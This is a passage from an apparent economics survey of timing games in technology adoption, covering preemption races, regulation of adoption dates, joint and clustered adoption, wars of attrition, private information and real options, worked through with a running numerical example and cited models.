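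A harm that continues as long as the machine is in use makes adoption less valuable at every date. Other harms shrink as the technology matures, which is a reason to wait even if the machine is certain to be worthwhile in the end. Suppose that customers gain 6 a year, and that early models are crude, so installing the machine causes accidents that cost half its price at the time. Installing it in year 9.2 causes 40 of damage. Society in effect pays one and a half times the price, so the best date is when 20% of that larger sum has fallen to 16. This happens in year 13.2, when the damage is 27. Year 9.2 would be the best date without the accidents, but with them it is four years too early. In models of racing, the harm is a risk of disaster that the firms share with everyone else.

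### Regulating the date

Hoppe wrote in 2002 that economists had paid "far too little attention" to welfare and public policy in the timing of adoption. Studies that address them often find that rivalry leads firms to adopt too early, but not all of them treat early adoption as harmful.

*Untimely Entry* (Mills, 1991) starts from the finding that industries tend to attract too many firms when entrants have to pay set-up costs. Existing firms cut their output to make room for a newcomer, which keeps entry profitable beyond the point where it benefits society. Mills shows that set-up costs also distort the timing of entry, which raises the social cost of having too many firms. Of the remedies he compares, entry fees work best against both problems.

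The running example suggests why a fee can work well. Suppose customers gain 2 a year, so the best date is year 12.0, and the government charges 13.3 to whichever firm adopts first. Leading is then worth no more than following until year 12.0, so the first adoption moves to that date. Each firm still ends with 2, and the fee raises an amount worth 4 today. The firms lose nothing because the government collects money they would otherwise have spent on buying early. But the right fee depends on the customers' gain, and if they gain 6 a year, any fee on the first adopter causes a harmful delay.

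Limits on prices have a similar effect. Riordan (1992), in *Regulation and Preemptive Technology Adoption*, finds that price and entry regulation slows adoption in many cases by making preemption less attractive, and that society benefits from the delay. If a price cap in the running example reduced a sole adopter's profit from 10 a year to 8, the first adoption would move from year 9.2 to year 12.0. Regulation can also discourage one firm so much that the order of adoption changes, and then one firm adopts later and the other earlier than without regulation.

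Whether firms fix their adoption dates or react to rivals also affects welfare. Chevalier-Roignant, Huchzermeier and Trigeorgis (2010), in *Market-Entry Sequencing under Uncertainty*, find that firms enter at the socially best times when they ignore their rivals' moves but not when they react to them, so knowing more about a rival can make society worse off. This conclusion depends on how much of the benefit the firms keep, since in the running example, committed dates are best for society only if outsiders gain nothing from the first adoption. Zormpas and Ruble (2021), in *The dynamics of preemptive and follower investments with overlapping ownership*, study rival firms that share some owners and so care about each other's profits. The follower enters later, so the leader can expect a longer time alone and the race to be first becomes more intense. Zormpas and Ruble count this as a benefit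 and weigh it against the harm to customers of facing a single seller for longer.

Riordan applied his model to cable television and telephone companies in the United States, both potential adopters of fiber-optic networks. A cross-ownership ban restricted telephone companies from entering the cable business. He concluded that the case for lifting the ban depended on how far telephone companies could deploy a superior technology, and that new regulation of the cable companies would strengthen that case.

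## When the rewards lead firms to wait

Regulation can slow a race by making it less profitable to be first, but in some markets the profits alone can hold firms back. In the running example, the first adoption came in year 9.2, and that date depended on several features of the example. A firm without the machine earned the same whatever its rival did, there were only two firms, the follower's machine was cheaper than the leader's but no better, and a firm could threaten to buy without spending anything. Changing any one of these can weaken the race or stop it.

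### Late joint adoption

Suppose two firms already sell an older product and each earn 10 a year. If one adopts the new machine, it earns 17 and the other's profit falls to 8. If both adopt, each earns 14. The price of the machine and the interest rate are the same as before. These profits meet the conditions that Hoppe lists for Reinganum's model, since adoption adds 7 a year to the first adopter's profit and 6 to the second's.

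Once its rival has adopted, a firm gains 6 a year by adopting too, so it follows in year 19.0, when 20% of the price has fallen to 6. If both firms buy on the same day, each gains only 4 a year, and the best day to buy is in year 23.0. The table shows what each firm gets, including its profits from the older product. If neither firm ever bought the machine, each would get 100.

| Year of first adoption | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Payoff to each if both buy at once |
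|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 86.6 | 95.5 | 77.6 |
| 12.0 | **98.5** | **98.5** | 94 |
| 15.0 | 101.2 | 100 | 99 |
| 17.4 | 101.6 | 101 | 100.9 |
| 19.0 | 101.5 | 101.5 | 101.5 |
| 23.0 | **102** | **102** | **102** |

If each firm expects the other to wait until year 23.0, each gets 102 by waiting too. A firm that breaks away does best by buying in year 17.4, but it gets only 101.6 because its rival would follow a year and a half later. Neither firm gains by breaking away, so joint adoption in year 23.0 is an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Tirole had this case in mind when they wrote that late adoption can survive if the gain from preemption is small enough.

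But if each firm expects the other to buy as soon as leading pays better than following, the usual undercutting argument applies. One firm adopts in year 12.0, at a price of 60, the other follows in year 19.0, and each gets 98.5. Each would have got 100 if the machine had never existed. Neither can secure that 100 by refusing to buy, because its profit drops to 8 a year once its rival adopts.

Prices and profits don't determine which of these outcomes occurs. The same two firms, facing the same machine, may buy together in year 23.0 or race and buy in years 12.0 and 19.0, depending on what each expects the other to do.

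Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, note that Fudenberg and Tirole found a continuum of patient outcomes, and that in each one the leader's payoff when the firms adopt must be higher than at any earlier date. Here, in year 19.4, the payoff from joint adoption passes the earlier peak of 101.6, so any joint date from then until year 23.0 is an equilibrium. A plan to buy together after year 23.0 would fail because either firm could buy in year 23.0, have the other follow at once, and get 102.

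Fudenberg and Tirole argued that firms would naturally settle on the equilibrium that is best for both. The argument is reasonable, but it requires each firm to trust its rival to wait. In year 17.4, a firm can get 101.6 by buying first. If it waits, it gets 102 if its rival also waits until year 23.0, but only 101 if its rival buys moments later. Waiting is worthwhile only if the firm thinks its rival is more than 62.5% likely to wait.

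Firms that commit to their dates in advance could not wait together like this. If B had bound itself to year 23.0, A could buy in year 17.4 and have the lead for five and a half years, which is worth 103.1. Without that commitment, A's lead would be short, because B could see the purchase and respond. The firms' ability to watch each other started the race in the running example, but here it also lets them wait together.

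Whether the firms can wait together depends on how much a sole adopter earns. At 18 a year instead of 17, breaking away in year 16.1 would be worth exactly 102. Above 18, the firms can no longer wait together, so they race to adopt. Joint delay was impossible in the running example because a firm lost nothing when its rival adopted. The follower's best date was therefore also the best date for a joint purchase, and a firm always gained by buying somewhat earlier. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler observe that constant profits before adoption rule out late joint adoption in their model too. Even if a firm loses when its rival adopts, the two may not be able to wait together. In the variant where a rival's adoption ends the older product's earnings of 2 a year, joint adoption is worth at most 20.5 and breaking away is worth 24.5.

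Joint adoption can also be the only equilibrium. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* finds that this happens when demand is very volatile or the market's average growth rate is close to the risk-free interest rate. The firms then adopt together on the date that is best for society.

Firms may also adopt together because they benefit from each other's presence. *Networks, Options and Preemption* (Mason and Weeds, 2000) gives the example of two entrepreneurs who can each open a shop on a street with three sites, one in the middle and one at each end. Two shops can share delivery costs or attract more shoppers. An entrepreneur who takes the middle site earns more while alone but faces tougher price competition later, and the rival puts off opening. If the first shop goes to one end instead, the second opens at the other end immediately.

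Mason and Weeds compare this with what the two firms would do if they cooperated. In their model, firms adopt one after the other too often, but never adopt together when they should adopt separately. An aggressive leader ignores the benefit its rival would get from adopting at the same time. When the firms race for the lead, the leader also adopts too early. Benefits from each other's adoption therefore make it possible, but not certain, that firms will adopt together.

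### A race for second place

With three or more firms, competition to be second can remove the gain from being first. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler discovered this mechanism in a model like the running example, where firms earn nothing before they adopt.

Suppose that three firms can buy the machine. A sole adopter earns 10 a year, two adopters earn 9 each, and three adopters earn 4 each. The last firm buys in year 23.0, as before, and its payoff is 2. Being second is much better than being third, because the second firm earns 9 a year until the third arrives. Once one firm has adopted, the other two therefore race for second place until it is worth no more than third place. Writing x for e^(−0.1t) again, this requires

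90x − 200x² − 5 = 2

The solution is x = 0.35, which is year 10.5, when the machine costs 70.

A firm that wanted the market to itself would have to buy even earlier. But before year 13.9, its stand-alone date, a firm earning 10 a year does better by waiting. So no firm tries to adopt before year 10.5, and the first two adopt together. Both buyers get 2, the same as the third firm, whereas the accidental joint purchase in the two-firm example cost each firm 16.

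If two adopters earn 6 each instead of 9, being second is less attractive, and the race for second place brings the second adoption forward only to year 16.1. That leaves time for a profitable monopoly, so firms also race to be first, and the first adoption comes in year 12.0. The dividing line is a profit of 7 each, at which the second adoption would come exactly in year 13.9.

The same comparison works for any number of firms. The last firm adopts on its stand-alone date. For each earlier place, if the next adoption comes no later than the stand-alone date for that place, the two happen together. Otherwise the firms race for the place until it is worth the same as the next one. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler illustrate this with five firms, whose profits fall from 340 for a sole adopter to 270 each when all five have adopted. If three adopters earn 300 each, all five firms adopt at different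 dates. If they earn 308, the second and third firms adopt together, and if they earn 316, the first three do. Clusters can form anywhere in the sequence except at the end, as long as every firm eventually finds the machine worth buying.

In this model, all firms end with equal payoffs, however many firms there are, but this is not true of adoption games in general. The result requires that rivals do not affect a firm's profit before it adopts, so that a follower's payoff does not depend on exactly when earlier firms adopted.

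Researchers studying numerically controlled machine tools, cash machines in banks and optical scanners in grocery stores found that firms became more likely to adopt once a rival had. They took this as a sign that firms learn from one another or that adoption by one firm benefits the rest. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler show that preemption alone can produce the same pattern, even though each adoption lowers the profits of later adopters. An economist who knew the price path could still infer profits from a cluster. If two firms adopted in year 10.5 and a third in year 23.0, three adopters must earn 4 each and two must earn 9 each. A sole adopter's profit must lie between 9 and 14, because above 14 a firm would have bought before year 10.5.

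The threat of preemption no longer makes the first two firms buy at different times, but it still wastes money. Both pay 70 for a machine that either would rather have bought later, and neither does better than the firm that bought last.

### A better product for the firm that waits

In the running example, the follower buys the same machine as the leader at a lower price. If the technology itself improves, the follower may instead end up with a better product and may earn more than the leader.

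*Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) models two firms that can each launch one product. The quality of the best available technology rises steadily, but a product's quality stays at the level available when it was launched. The leader earns monopoly profits until the second firm launches. After that, the firms' profits depend on the quality gap between their products, so the second firm chooses how long to keep developing before it enters.

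The later the leader launches, the more it earns, up to a peak, after which its payoff falls. At early dates, following is worth more than leading because the technology is still poor. If leading becomes as valuable as following before the peak, the firms race, and the leader launches earlier than it would like, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. If this happens only after the peak, one firm launches on the date it would have chosen anyway, and the other follows with a better product and earns more than the first. Dutta and colleagues call this a maturation equilibrium. The firms dissipate no rent, since the first has no reason to hurry.

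In their worked example, buyers differ in how much they will pay for quality. The keenest would pay 1 for each unit of quality and the least keen would pay nothing. Quality rises by one unit a year, and the interest rate is 10%. One firm launches in year 7.4 and earns 1.9 a year until the other launches ten years later. From then on, the first firm earns 1.1 a year and the second earns 4.4. Discounted to the start, the first firm's profits are worth 7.5 and the second's 7.8.

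The advantage of being second comes from differences among buyers. The better product goes to the keen buyers and the older one to the rest, so the firms do not have to compete as hard on price. In the example, a modest change in demand removes this advantage. If the least keen buyer would pay a quarter as much for quality as the keenest, the race returns, and the first firm launches in year 7.3 for fear of being beaten, although it would prefer year 9.4. Dutta and colleagues say that maturation requires "sufficient" diversity. By their formulas this requirement is severe, because the least keen buyer must value quality at no more than about 3.4% of what the keenest does.

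In the maturation outcome, the established firm launches before the newcomer, though it might be expected to launch later because it has more to lose from replacing its old product. Both firms would rather be second, but the newcomer is better placed to wait because its own best date for going first comes earlier. By letting that date pass, it shows that it intends to wait, and the established firm then does best to launch first with the weaker product.

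In *Innovation timing games*, Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube (2005) developed a method for solving games in which the leader's payoff may rise and fall several times, and applied it to two standard cases. When the technology lowers production costs, firms play a waiting game with a second-mover advantage at any level of research spending, but when it improves the product, they do so only if research is expensive. So the second-mover advantage does not require buyers to differ as widely as they do in Dutta and colleagues' example.

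Loyal early customers can weaken the incentive to wait. Smirnov and Wait modify the case of falling production costs so that a firm keeps more of the market the longer it has been alone in it. Two firms that entered together would split the customers equally, while a firm with a lead of two periods would keep 82% of them. A later entrant has lower production costs but fewer people to sell to. Smirnov and Wait find that games of this broader type can have several equilibria, including ones in which both firms adopt together and ones in which one firm adopts first and the second earns more.

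### Waiting for the other firm to move

Firms in a preemption game each fear that the other will go first, but a second-mover advantage can lead to a war of attrition, in which each firm hopes that the other will go first and both lose profits while they wait.

Steg and Thijssen (2015), in *Quick or Persistent?*, use two coffee shops to show how a small change in profit can turn a preemption game into a waiting game. The shops run similar franchises in the same town, and price competition keeps their profits at zero. Either can pay to switch to a different franchise, after which each shop has a market of its own. Suppose the shop that stays would earn 10 a year, switching costs 30, and the interest rate is 10%. Staying while the other switches is worth 100. If the new franchise would earn 14 a year, switching is worth 140 − 30 = 110, so each shop wants to switch first. If it would earn only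 12, switching is worth 90. Both shops still gain if one of them switches, but each would rather be the one that stays. The change from one game to the other comes when the new franchise would earn 13 a year, which makes switching and staying worth the same.

In the second case, each shop might switch at a random moment. Delaying a switch worth 90 costs a shop 9 a year in interest, but the shop gains 10 if the other switches first. The expected gain from waiting equals this cost if the other shop switches at a rate of 0.9 a year, or about a 0.25% chance each day. On average, it takes nearly seven months for one of them to switch. Each shop's expected payoff is then 90, whereas tossing a coin at the start to decide who switches first would give each an average of 95.

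This war of attrition is wasteful for the same reason as preemption, because competing for the better position uses up its extra value. The firms move too late and each ends with what the shop that switches gets, whereas in the running example's race they moved too early and each ended with what the follower gets.

The maturation equilibrium also assumes that the firms have settled which will go first. The early firm launches in year 7.4 because it expects the other to wait, but either firm could hope to be the follower, which is the better role. Steg and Thijssen note that when firms do best by coming second, equilibria without randomness usually treat the firms differently and leave open which firm takes which role. If the two firms in the example have not settled this, both may wait past year 7.4, but not for long. After about four months, leading becomes worth as much as following, and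 from then on each would rather be first. Steg and Thijssen also show that when profits change unpredictably, firms can move from a war of attrition into a race before either has launched.

Waiting can even be profitable in itself. Stańczak and Struski (2026), in *A Reverse War of Attrition*, study two retailers that hold stock bought before its replacement cost rose and still make money at the old price. The first to raise its price sends customers to the other, which briefly earns more but runs down its stock faster and may end up advertising a low price with nothing left to sell. Unlike a firm in a standard war of attrition, each retailer earns money while it waits, but the last to move incurs a penalty. Stańczak and Struski assume that the retailers commit to dates for raising their prices, as a shop does when it books a promotion, and find that each picks its date at random. A firm that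 keeps selling an old product instead of replacing it faces a similar choice.

### Threats that cost money

Firms may also wait because threatening a rival is expensive. That is why rivals barely affect the investor in Mills's model, where investment proceeds in steps.

Suppose that, in the running example, a firm has to prepare a site before it can install a machine, that preparing it costs 1, and that everyone can see when a firm has done so. If only A has a site, B cannot install a machine without warning A. If B prepared a site too, the usual race would follow and leave B with 2 before the cost of the site. B also gets about 2 if it does nothing until year 23.0, so it has no reason to pay for a site early and stays out. A can therefore wait safely until year 13.9 and keep nearly all of the 6.5 that a guaranteed lead is worth.

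The firms still have a reason to compete for the first site, since leading is worth 4.5 more than following. But a firm can spend only 1 on a site, even if it prepares one on the first day, so it cannot waste the whole 4.5. If preparing a site cost almost as much as the machine, the race would reappear at that stage. It would also reappear if B could prepare a site and install a machine before A noticed.

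Mills compared his results with the theory of patent races, in which a firm with a small head start can make its rival drop out. He also drew a parallel with the theory of contestable markets, in which the possibility of entry keeps prices down even if there is only one seller. This requires that a newcomer can enter and leave without losing money. If entry costs money that a firm cannot recover, the threat weakens and the seller keeps its profits. Similarly, preemption dissipates rents only if a firm can stay ready to move at little or no cost.

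Ruiz-Aliseda (2016), in *Preemptive investments under uncertainty, credibility and first mover advantages*, questions the dissipation result in a market where firms can leave as well as enter. Demand grows until an unpredictable date and then declines, and the two firms differ only in what their assets would earn elsewhere. In the running example, the leader could count on keeping its position because it could never sell its machine. When firms can move their assets out of a declining market, an early entrant has to consider which firm will stay longer.

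## When firms cannot see each other or the technology clearly

The race to year 9.2 requires each firm to be certain that its rival is ready to buy and that the machine will earn what everyone expects. Firms are usually unsure of both. Some of these doubts slow the race, and others turn it into a waiting game.

### A rival that may be unable to go first

In *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, Hendricks (1992) assumes that each firm is either an innovator or an imitator. An innovator can adopt at any time. An imitator lacks the equipment and skilled staff to go first, but can copy a rival that has already adopted. Each firm knows only its own type.

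Suppose that in the running example each firm thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is an imitator, and that the firms make decisions once a day. If everyone expects an innovator to buy in year 9.2 and A lets the day pass, B concludes that A is an imitator. B then no longer fears being beaten and waits until year 13.9, its best date. But this gives A a reason to let the day pass even if it is an innovator, because it can then buy just before B does. So in equilibrium innovators cannot be certain to buy in year 9.2. For the same reason, they cannot be certain to buy on any later day, until the last one before year 13.9.

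In Hendricks's equilibrium, innovators wait for a while and then buy at random moments. B buys at a rate that leaves A indifferent between buying now and waiting a little longer. A gains from waiting because the machine gets cheaper, but loses if B buys in the meantime. Each day without a purchase makes it more likely that the other firm is an imitator. This probability reaches 100% in year 13.9, by which time any innovator would have bought.

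An innovator must expect the same payoff from every date at which it might buy. If it waits until year 13.9, it gets 6.5 if its rival is an imitator and 2 otherwise, for an average of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6.5 = 2.45. The earliest it might buy is therefore year 9.4, when leading is worth 2.45. If both firms are innovators, there is a 90% chance that one has bought by year 9.7. The two firms have the same expected payoff, but the leader ends up with more than the follower.

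Hendricks concludes that even an arbitrarily small doubt prevents rents from being dissipated. In the running example, a doubt of 1% prevents full dissipation but raises an innovator's payoff only from 2 to 2.045. Hendricks also shows that the outcome approaches Fudenberg and Tirole's as the doubt vanishes.

A small doubt can matter more if the follower's payoff also rises with time. Hendricks approximates the two payoffs by straight lines, the leader's rising at a rate a and the follower's at a lower rate b, from the moment when they are equal. If T is the time from that moment to the leader's best date and q is the chance that a rival is an imitator, innovators hold off for

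T × q^((a − b)/a)

When q = 5% and the follower's payoff is constant, as in the running example, firms hold off for only 5% of the period. If the follower's payoff rises 90% as fast as the leader's, they hold off for 74% of it, because a firm that loses little by being beaten has little reason to hurry.

A laboratory experiment by McKelvey and Palfrey gives some support to Hendricks's argument. Two players took turns choosing whether to end a game or let the stakes grow. Players who reasoned backward from the end would have stopped at the first move, but only 37 of 662 games ended there. The results fitted very well with a model in which players thought their opponent might be an altruist who never stops first. Hendricks's imitator is unable to go first rather than unwilling, but the possibility of facing one has the same effect on the other player.

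### A rival whose progress is secret

In the running example, everyone can see the price of the machine, but in research a firm may not know how far its rival has got. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, model two firms whose inventions improve by random amounts at random times. Each firm pays a running cost for research and can end the race at any moment by patenting what it has. It sees its own improvements, but all it knows about its rival is that the rival has not yet patented.

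A firm patents once its invention is worth more than a threshold, which falls over time. At the start, the rival has probably made no progress and is unlikely to patent soon, so the firm can wait for a valuable invention. Later, the rival has had time to make several improvements, and the next one may be enough for it to patent.

Suppose each firm makes an improvement every two years on average, and research costs 1 a year. Improvements add an average of 10 to the value of the firm's patent and follow an exponential distribution, so small ones are more common than large ones. The interest rate is 10%, and the firm that fails to patent first gets nothing. Research then adds 5 − 1 = 4 a year to the patent's value, so a firm without a rival would wait until that value reached 40, when the interest lost by not patenting would also be 4 a year. By Hopenhayn and Squintani's formulas, a firm with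 a hidden rival starts with a threshold of 34.5, because the rival has only about a 3% chance of reaching that value with a single improvement. The threshold then falls toward 6.7, the level for a firm that assumes its rival will patent after any improvement.

If each firm could see the other's progress, the fall would happen at once. Each would fear that the other was about to patent and would settle for a less valuable invention, which would make the other more afraid. In the example, the race would end by the time the two inventions were worth a combined 13.3. Hopenhayn and Squintani prove more generally that the race lasts longer on average when progress is secret, so the public learns of inventions later. They suggest that more leaks between research firms may help explain why patenting accelerated after the mid-1980s.

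The delay can benefit the firms. Two firms that pooled their information and shared the proceeds would wait longer than competing firms do, at least late in the race. They would wait longer throughout if the loser's payoff does not depend on the quality of the winner's invention, as in the example. Secrecy then brings the competitors closer to the date they would choose together.

Stronger patents can lengthen the race too. They make the current invention worth more, but they also raise the value of further improvements. The second effect is larger when research is expensive compared with developing the finished invention. In the example, where development costs nothing, firms that could keep only half of an invention's value would eventually patent inventions worth 5 instead of 6.7.

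### A rival that may not exist

A firm may not know whether it has a rival. In Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2010), *Potential Competition in Preemption Games*, two players each get an idea at a random, secret date and can use it at any time from then on. The first to use it wins everything. Until one of them does, neither knows whether the other has had the idea.

The running example fits this model if a second machine would earn nothing. The first row of the table covers a firm without rivals, and the last row covers a race between two firms that know about each other. In the rows between them, each firm becomes able to buy at a random date.

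| Chance per year that the other firm becomes able to buy | Earliest purchase | Firms buy as soon as they can from | Payoff to a firm able to buy from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | Year 13.9 | – | 12.5 |
| 2% | Year 9.9 | Year 13.0 | 9.6 |
| 5% | Year 8.6 | Year 12.0 | 6.6 |
| 10% | Year 7.8 | Year 11.0 | 3.7 |
| Rival certain from the start | Year 6.9 | – | 0 |

With a 10% chance, the payoff from buying first grows by more than 10% a year until year 11.0. If every firm bought as soon as it could, a firm able to buy earlier would do better to wait until then. But if all these firms waited until year 11.0, each would want to buy just before the others. So they buy at different times between years 7.8 and 11.0. Over this period, the growth in the payoff from going first exactly offsets the growing chance that a rival has already bought. A firm that becomes able to buy after year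 11.0 does so immediately, because the price is falling too slowly to justify the risk of waiting.

Competition is fiercest at the beginning of this period, in year 7.8, when each firm buys at a rate of about 1 a year. By year 11.0 the rate has fallen to 0.1. Bobtcheff and Mariotti predict that in general the rate of first moves falls and then may rise again, which would make patenting U-shaped over time.

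The model approaches Fudenberg and Tirole's race as the rival's arrival becomes immediate, and Reinganum's outcome with committed dates as that arrival becomes very unlikely. A firm that suspects it has a rival therefore adopts earlier than one that knows it is alone, but later than one that knows it has a rival.

In all three models, hiding information about the rival delays the first move, but a long period without a move affects the firms differently. Hendricks's innovators become less afraid of being beaten, because imitators never become innovators and each day without a move makes it more likely that the rival is an imitator. Hopenhayn and Squintani's firms become more afraid, because a rival that has not patented is still making progress. Bobtcheff and Mariotti's firms have reason for both reactions. If neither has bought by year 11.0, each can be sure that the other has not yet been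 able to, but that could change at any moment, so a firm that can buy no longer waits.

The same reasoning applies to groups. *Clock Games* (Brunnermeier and Morgan, 2008) studies several players who learn at different times that an opportunity has arisen, such as the chance to launch a product. Each can take a payoff that grows with time, but the game ends once a certain number have done so, and the rest get less. A player who knew exactly when the others had learned could move just before them. This becomes harder when the dates of learning are more spread out, and everyone waits longer. If players can observe one another's moves, the first move sets off all the others.

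### Waiting to find out whether the technology works

Even a firm without rivals has a reason to wait if it is unsure what the technology is worth. Suppose a machine costs 40, now or later, and will earn either 10 a year forever or nothing, with equal chances. The firm will learn which in a year. At 10% interest, buying today is worth 50 − 40 = 10 on average. A firm that waits buys only if the news is good, so it has a 50% chance of gaining 60 a year from now, which is worth 27 today. Waiting lowers expected earnings by about 5 but cuts the expected cost from 40 to 18. The difference of 17 between the two payoffs is the option value of waiting, the gain from delaying an irreversible step until more is known.

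Firms tend to learn gradually whether a technology is profitable. Hoppe traces the theory of this learning to a 1982 model by Richard Jensen, in which a firm receives favorable and unfavorable signals and adopts once it is confident enough that the technology is profitable. The firm eventually adopts a profitable technology, but a run of misleading signals can lead it to adopt an unprofitable one. If it has to pay for information, it may give up on a profitable technology. Jensen later found that firms that are better at gathering information demand more confidence, and so tend to adopt later.

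A rival can eliminate the option value of waiting. If the first firm to buy the machine took the whole market, a firm that waited to learn whether it succeeded would get nothing, so each would rather buy today. They would buy even at worse odds, down to a 40% chance of success, where buying breaks even on average.

But if a rival can still buy later, the first purchase shows it whether the machine works. Hoppe added this feature to Fudenberg and Tirole's game. Suppose that in the running example the machine works with probability p and otherwise earns nothing, and that the first purchase reveals which is the case. The follower buys in year 23.0 only if the machine works, and its expected payoff is 2p. The leader, which pays either way, expects

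p × (100x − 6) − 200x²

| Chance that the machine works | Best date for a firm sure of leading | First adoption | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Year 13.9 | Year 9.2 | 2 | 2 |
| 80% | Year 16.1 | Year 12.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 64% | Year 18.3 | Year 18.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 60% | Year 19.0 | Year 19.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

As the chance of success falls, the race weakens, and at 64% it stops. Below that, a firm gains more by following than by leading, even if the leader adopts on its best date, so the firms play a waiting game. In Hoppe's model, where a firm also loses profit when its rival adopts, a small drop in the chance of success can abruptly raise both firms' payoffs by ending a wasteful race.

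The possibility of failure can also prevent the late joint adoption described in the previous section. Hendricks considers a small chance that adoption turns out to be too expensive. If the first adopter would then make a loss, each firm prefers to let the other go first, even by a moment, so they cannot agree to adopt together. Both wait past the best joint date, hoping that the other will test the technology. If the first adopter would profit even in the bad case, and by more than the follower, the firms race to adopt first again. In both cases, the small risk matters little if the gain from preemption is large, because innovators adopt before the risk becomes relevant.

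Firms' reluctance to go first can also come and go as the market grows. *A duopoly preemption game with two alternative stochastic investment choices* (Dahl and Stokkereit, 2019) models two firms choosing between two technologies of uncertain profitability. The second firm sees how well the first firm's choice turned out and can copy it at a lower cost. In one numerical example, the firms race within two separate ranges of demand and are more reluctant to go first at other levels.

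### A market whose value keeps changing

Some uncertainty does not depend on anyone's adopting. Demand for a product may rise and fall for reasons outside the firms' control, and all of them can watch it. The theory of real options, which treats the right to invest like a financial option, shows how long a single firm should wait in this case. Suppose that a project's value changes at random, with an average growth rate α and a volatility σ (the typical size of its yearly fluctuations, in percent), and that r is the interest rate. The firm should invest when the value reaches γ/(γ − 1) times the cost, where

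γ = 1/2 − α/σ² + √((α/σ² − 1/2)² + 2r/σ²)

With an interest rate of 10% and no average growth, the firm should wait until the project is worth 1.6 times its cost if volatility is 20%, and 3.5 times if it is 60%. Investing earlier would be profitable, but waiting lets the firm avoid investing just before the value falls.

In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, Weeds (2002) asks whether this delay survives competition. Two firms can each start a research project, and the first to succeed gets a patent. Success is random, and the patent's value changes unpredictably. Depending on the model's parameters, either competition reduces the value of waiting and one firm starts well before the other, or both firms hold back.

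The following version uses invented figures to show how this can happen. A project costs 10 to start and has a 5% chance of success each year. At an interest rate of 10%, it is worth a third of the patent's value if the firm is alone and a quarter if its rival is also doing research. The patent's value starts low and does not grow on average.

| Volatility | A firm with no rival starts when the patent is worth | Rivals that race start at | Rivals that wait for each other start at |
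|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47 | 36 and 58 | Not possible |
| 60% | 105 | 67 and 114 | 141 |

At a volatility of 20%, a firm that expected its rival to wait would gain by starting first, so the firms race and the first one starts too soon. At 60%, both firms can end up waiting, because starting first would bring the rival in before the leader had much chance of success. If they do, each waits until the patent is valuable enough to justify a project with competition, which is longer than a firm with no rival would wait. They can also still race, depending on what each expects of the other.

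The second outcome is striking because competition usually shortens delays. Weeds noted in a 1999 version of the paper that firms could delay investment longer than a single firm would. Weeds also found that they could wait longer than was best for them jointly, because each feared starting a patent race. In the example, a company that owned both projects would start the first when the patent was worth about 117, later than rivals that race but earlier than rivals that wait.

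Hoppe reports a similar result from her own model, in which firms do research to find out whether a technology is profitable. Even when the first-mover advantage is strong, a firm with a rival may require better prospects than a monopolist would before adopting. The firm with a rival gives up less profit by waiting, because competition would reduce its profit from adopting.

Delay can also be efficient. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* found this for joint adoption in very volatile or fast-growing markets. The formula for a single firm suggests why either condition might be enough. At a volatility of 20%, raising the growth rate from zero to 9%, just below the interest rate, raises the value at which the firm should invest from 1.6 to about 12 times the cost. The lead gained by investing early may then be worth less than waiting. If the market is neither very volatile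 nor fast-growing, the timing is not the best for society, and each firm's final capacity depends on the state of the market at the start.

Neither firm learns more about unpredictable demand by letting the other invest first, so both can wait for demand to reach the same level and adopt together. But when the technology is untested, the second firm to adopt learns from the first, which gives each a reason to let the other lead.

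| What firms do not know | Effect on timing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the rival is able to go first | Later than in a race between known innovators, though only slightly if the doubt is small and being beaten is costly | An innovator can pass for an imitator, so its rival has less reason to hurry |
| How far the rival's research has got | Later than if progress were public, with less willingness to wait as time passes | A firm cannot see when its rival is about to patent, but the danger grows |
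| Whether there is a rival | Earlier than for a firm that knows it is alone, later than with a known rival | A firm weighs the falling cost against the chance that someone else is ready |
| When others learned of the opportunity | Later, the more the dates of learning vary | A firm cannot tell whom it has to beat, or when |
| Whether the technology works, if only adoption can show it | Later, with a waiting game if success is unlikely enough | The follower learns from the leader's purchase without paying for the test |
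| What the market will be worth, if everyone can watch it | Early if the value is stable enough for a race; late, and sometimes joint, if it is volatile | Investing early gives up an option whose value rises with volatility |

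## Unequal firms and leads that are expected to erode

The two firms in the running example are identical, so each poses the greatest possible threat to the other. Real competitors are rarely so alike. Pawlina and Kort (2004), in *Real Options in an Asymmetric Duopoly*, list several reasons why one firm may pay less than another for the same technology. It may borrow more cheaply, have staff who learn to use outside inventions faster, or hold a government loan guarantee. Earlier purchases can also lower the cost. Some manufacturers gained little from the electronic controls they installed in the 1970s, but when microprocessors arrived in the 1980s, these firms could adopt the new equipment faster and at lower cost.

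### A rival with a more expensive machine

Suppose that firm B's price still starts at 200 but firm A's starts lower. Both prices fall at 10% a year, and profits are the same as in the running example. B would get 2 by following in year 23.0, so it would adopt first as soon as leading was worth that much. A can safely wait until then, so it adopts on that date or on its own preferred date, whichever is earlier.

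| A's starting price | A's preferred date as leader | Date when B would jump in | A adopts in | Brought forward by | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Year 13.9 | Year 9.2 | Year 9.2 | 4.7 years | 2 |
| 180 | Year 12.8 | Year 9.5 | Year 9.5 | 3.4 years | 5.7 |
| 150 | Year 11.0 | Year 10.2 | Year 10.2 | 0.8 years | 10.5 |
| 125 | Year 9.2 | Year 11.5 | Year 9.2 | 0 years | 14 |

(Each figure is rounded separately.) With a discount of 10%, A still adopts more than three years too early by its own standard. With a discount of 25%, the pressure to adopt early has almost gone, and with 37.5% A behaves as if B could not go first.

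A's discount makes its own preferred date earlier because the price reaches the right level sooner. It makes B's date later because A would follow sooner if B went first, leaving B less time alone in the market. When A's price starts at 150, A would follow in year 20.1 instead of year 23.0.

The two dates cross when A's starting price is about 142. Below that, B no longer affects A's timing, but B would still adopt first if A waited long enough, unless A's price starts below about 114. Pawlina and Kort's formula gives the same threshold, at which B's cost is 1.75 times A's. They also find that this critical ratio falls when profits are more volatile, so a smaller cost advantage is enough to free the leader from pressure.

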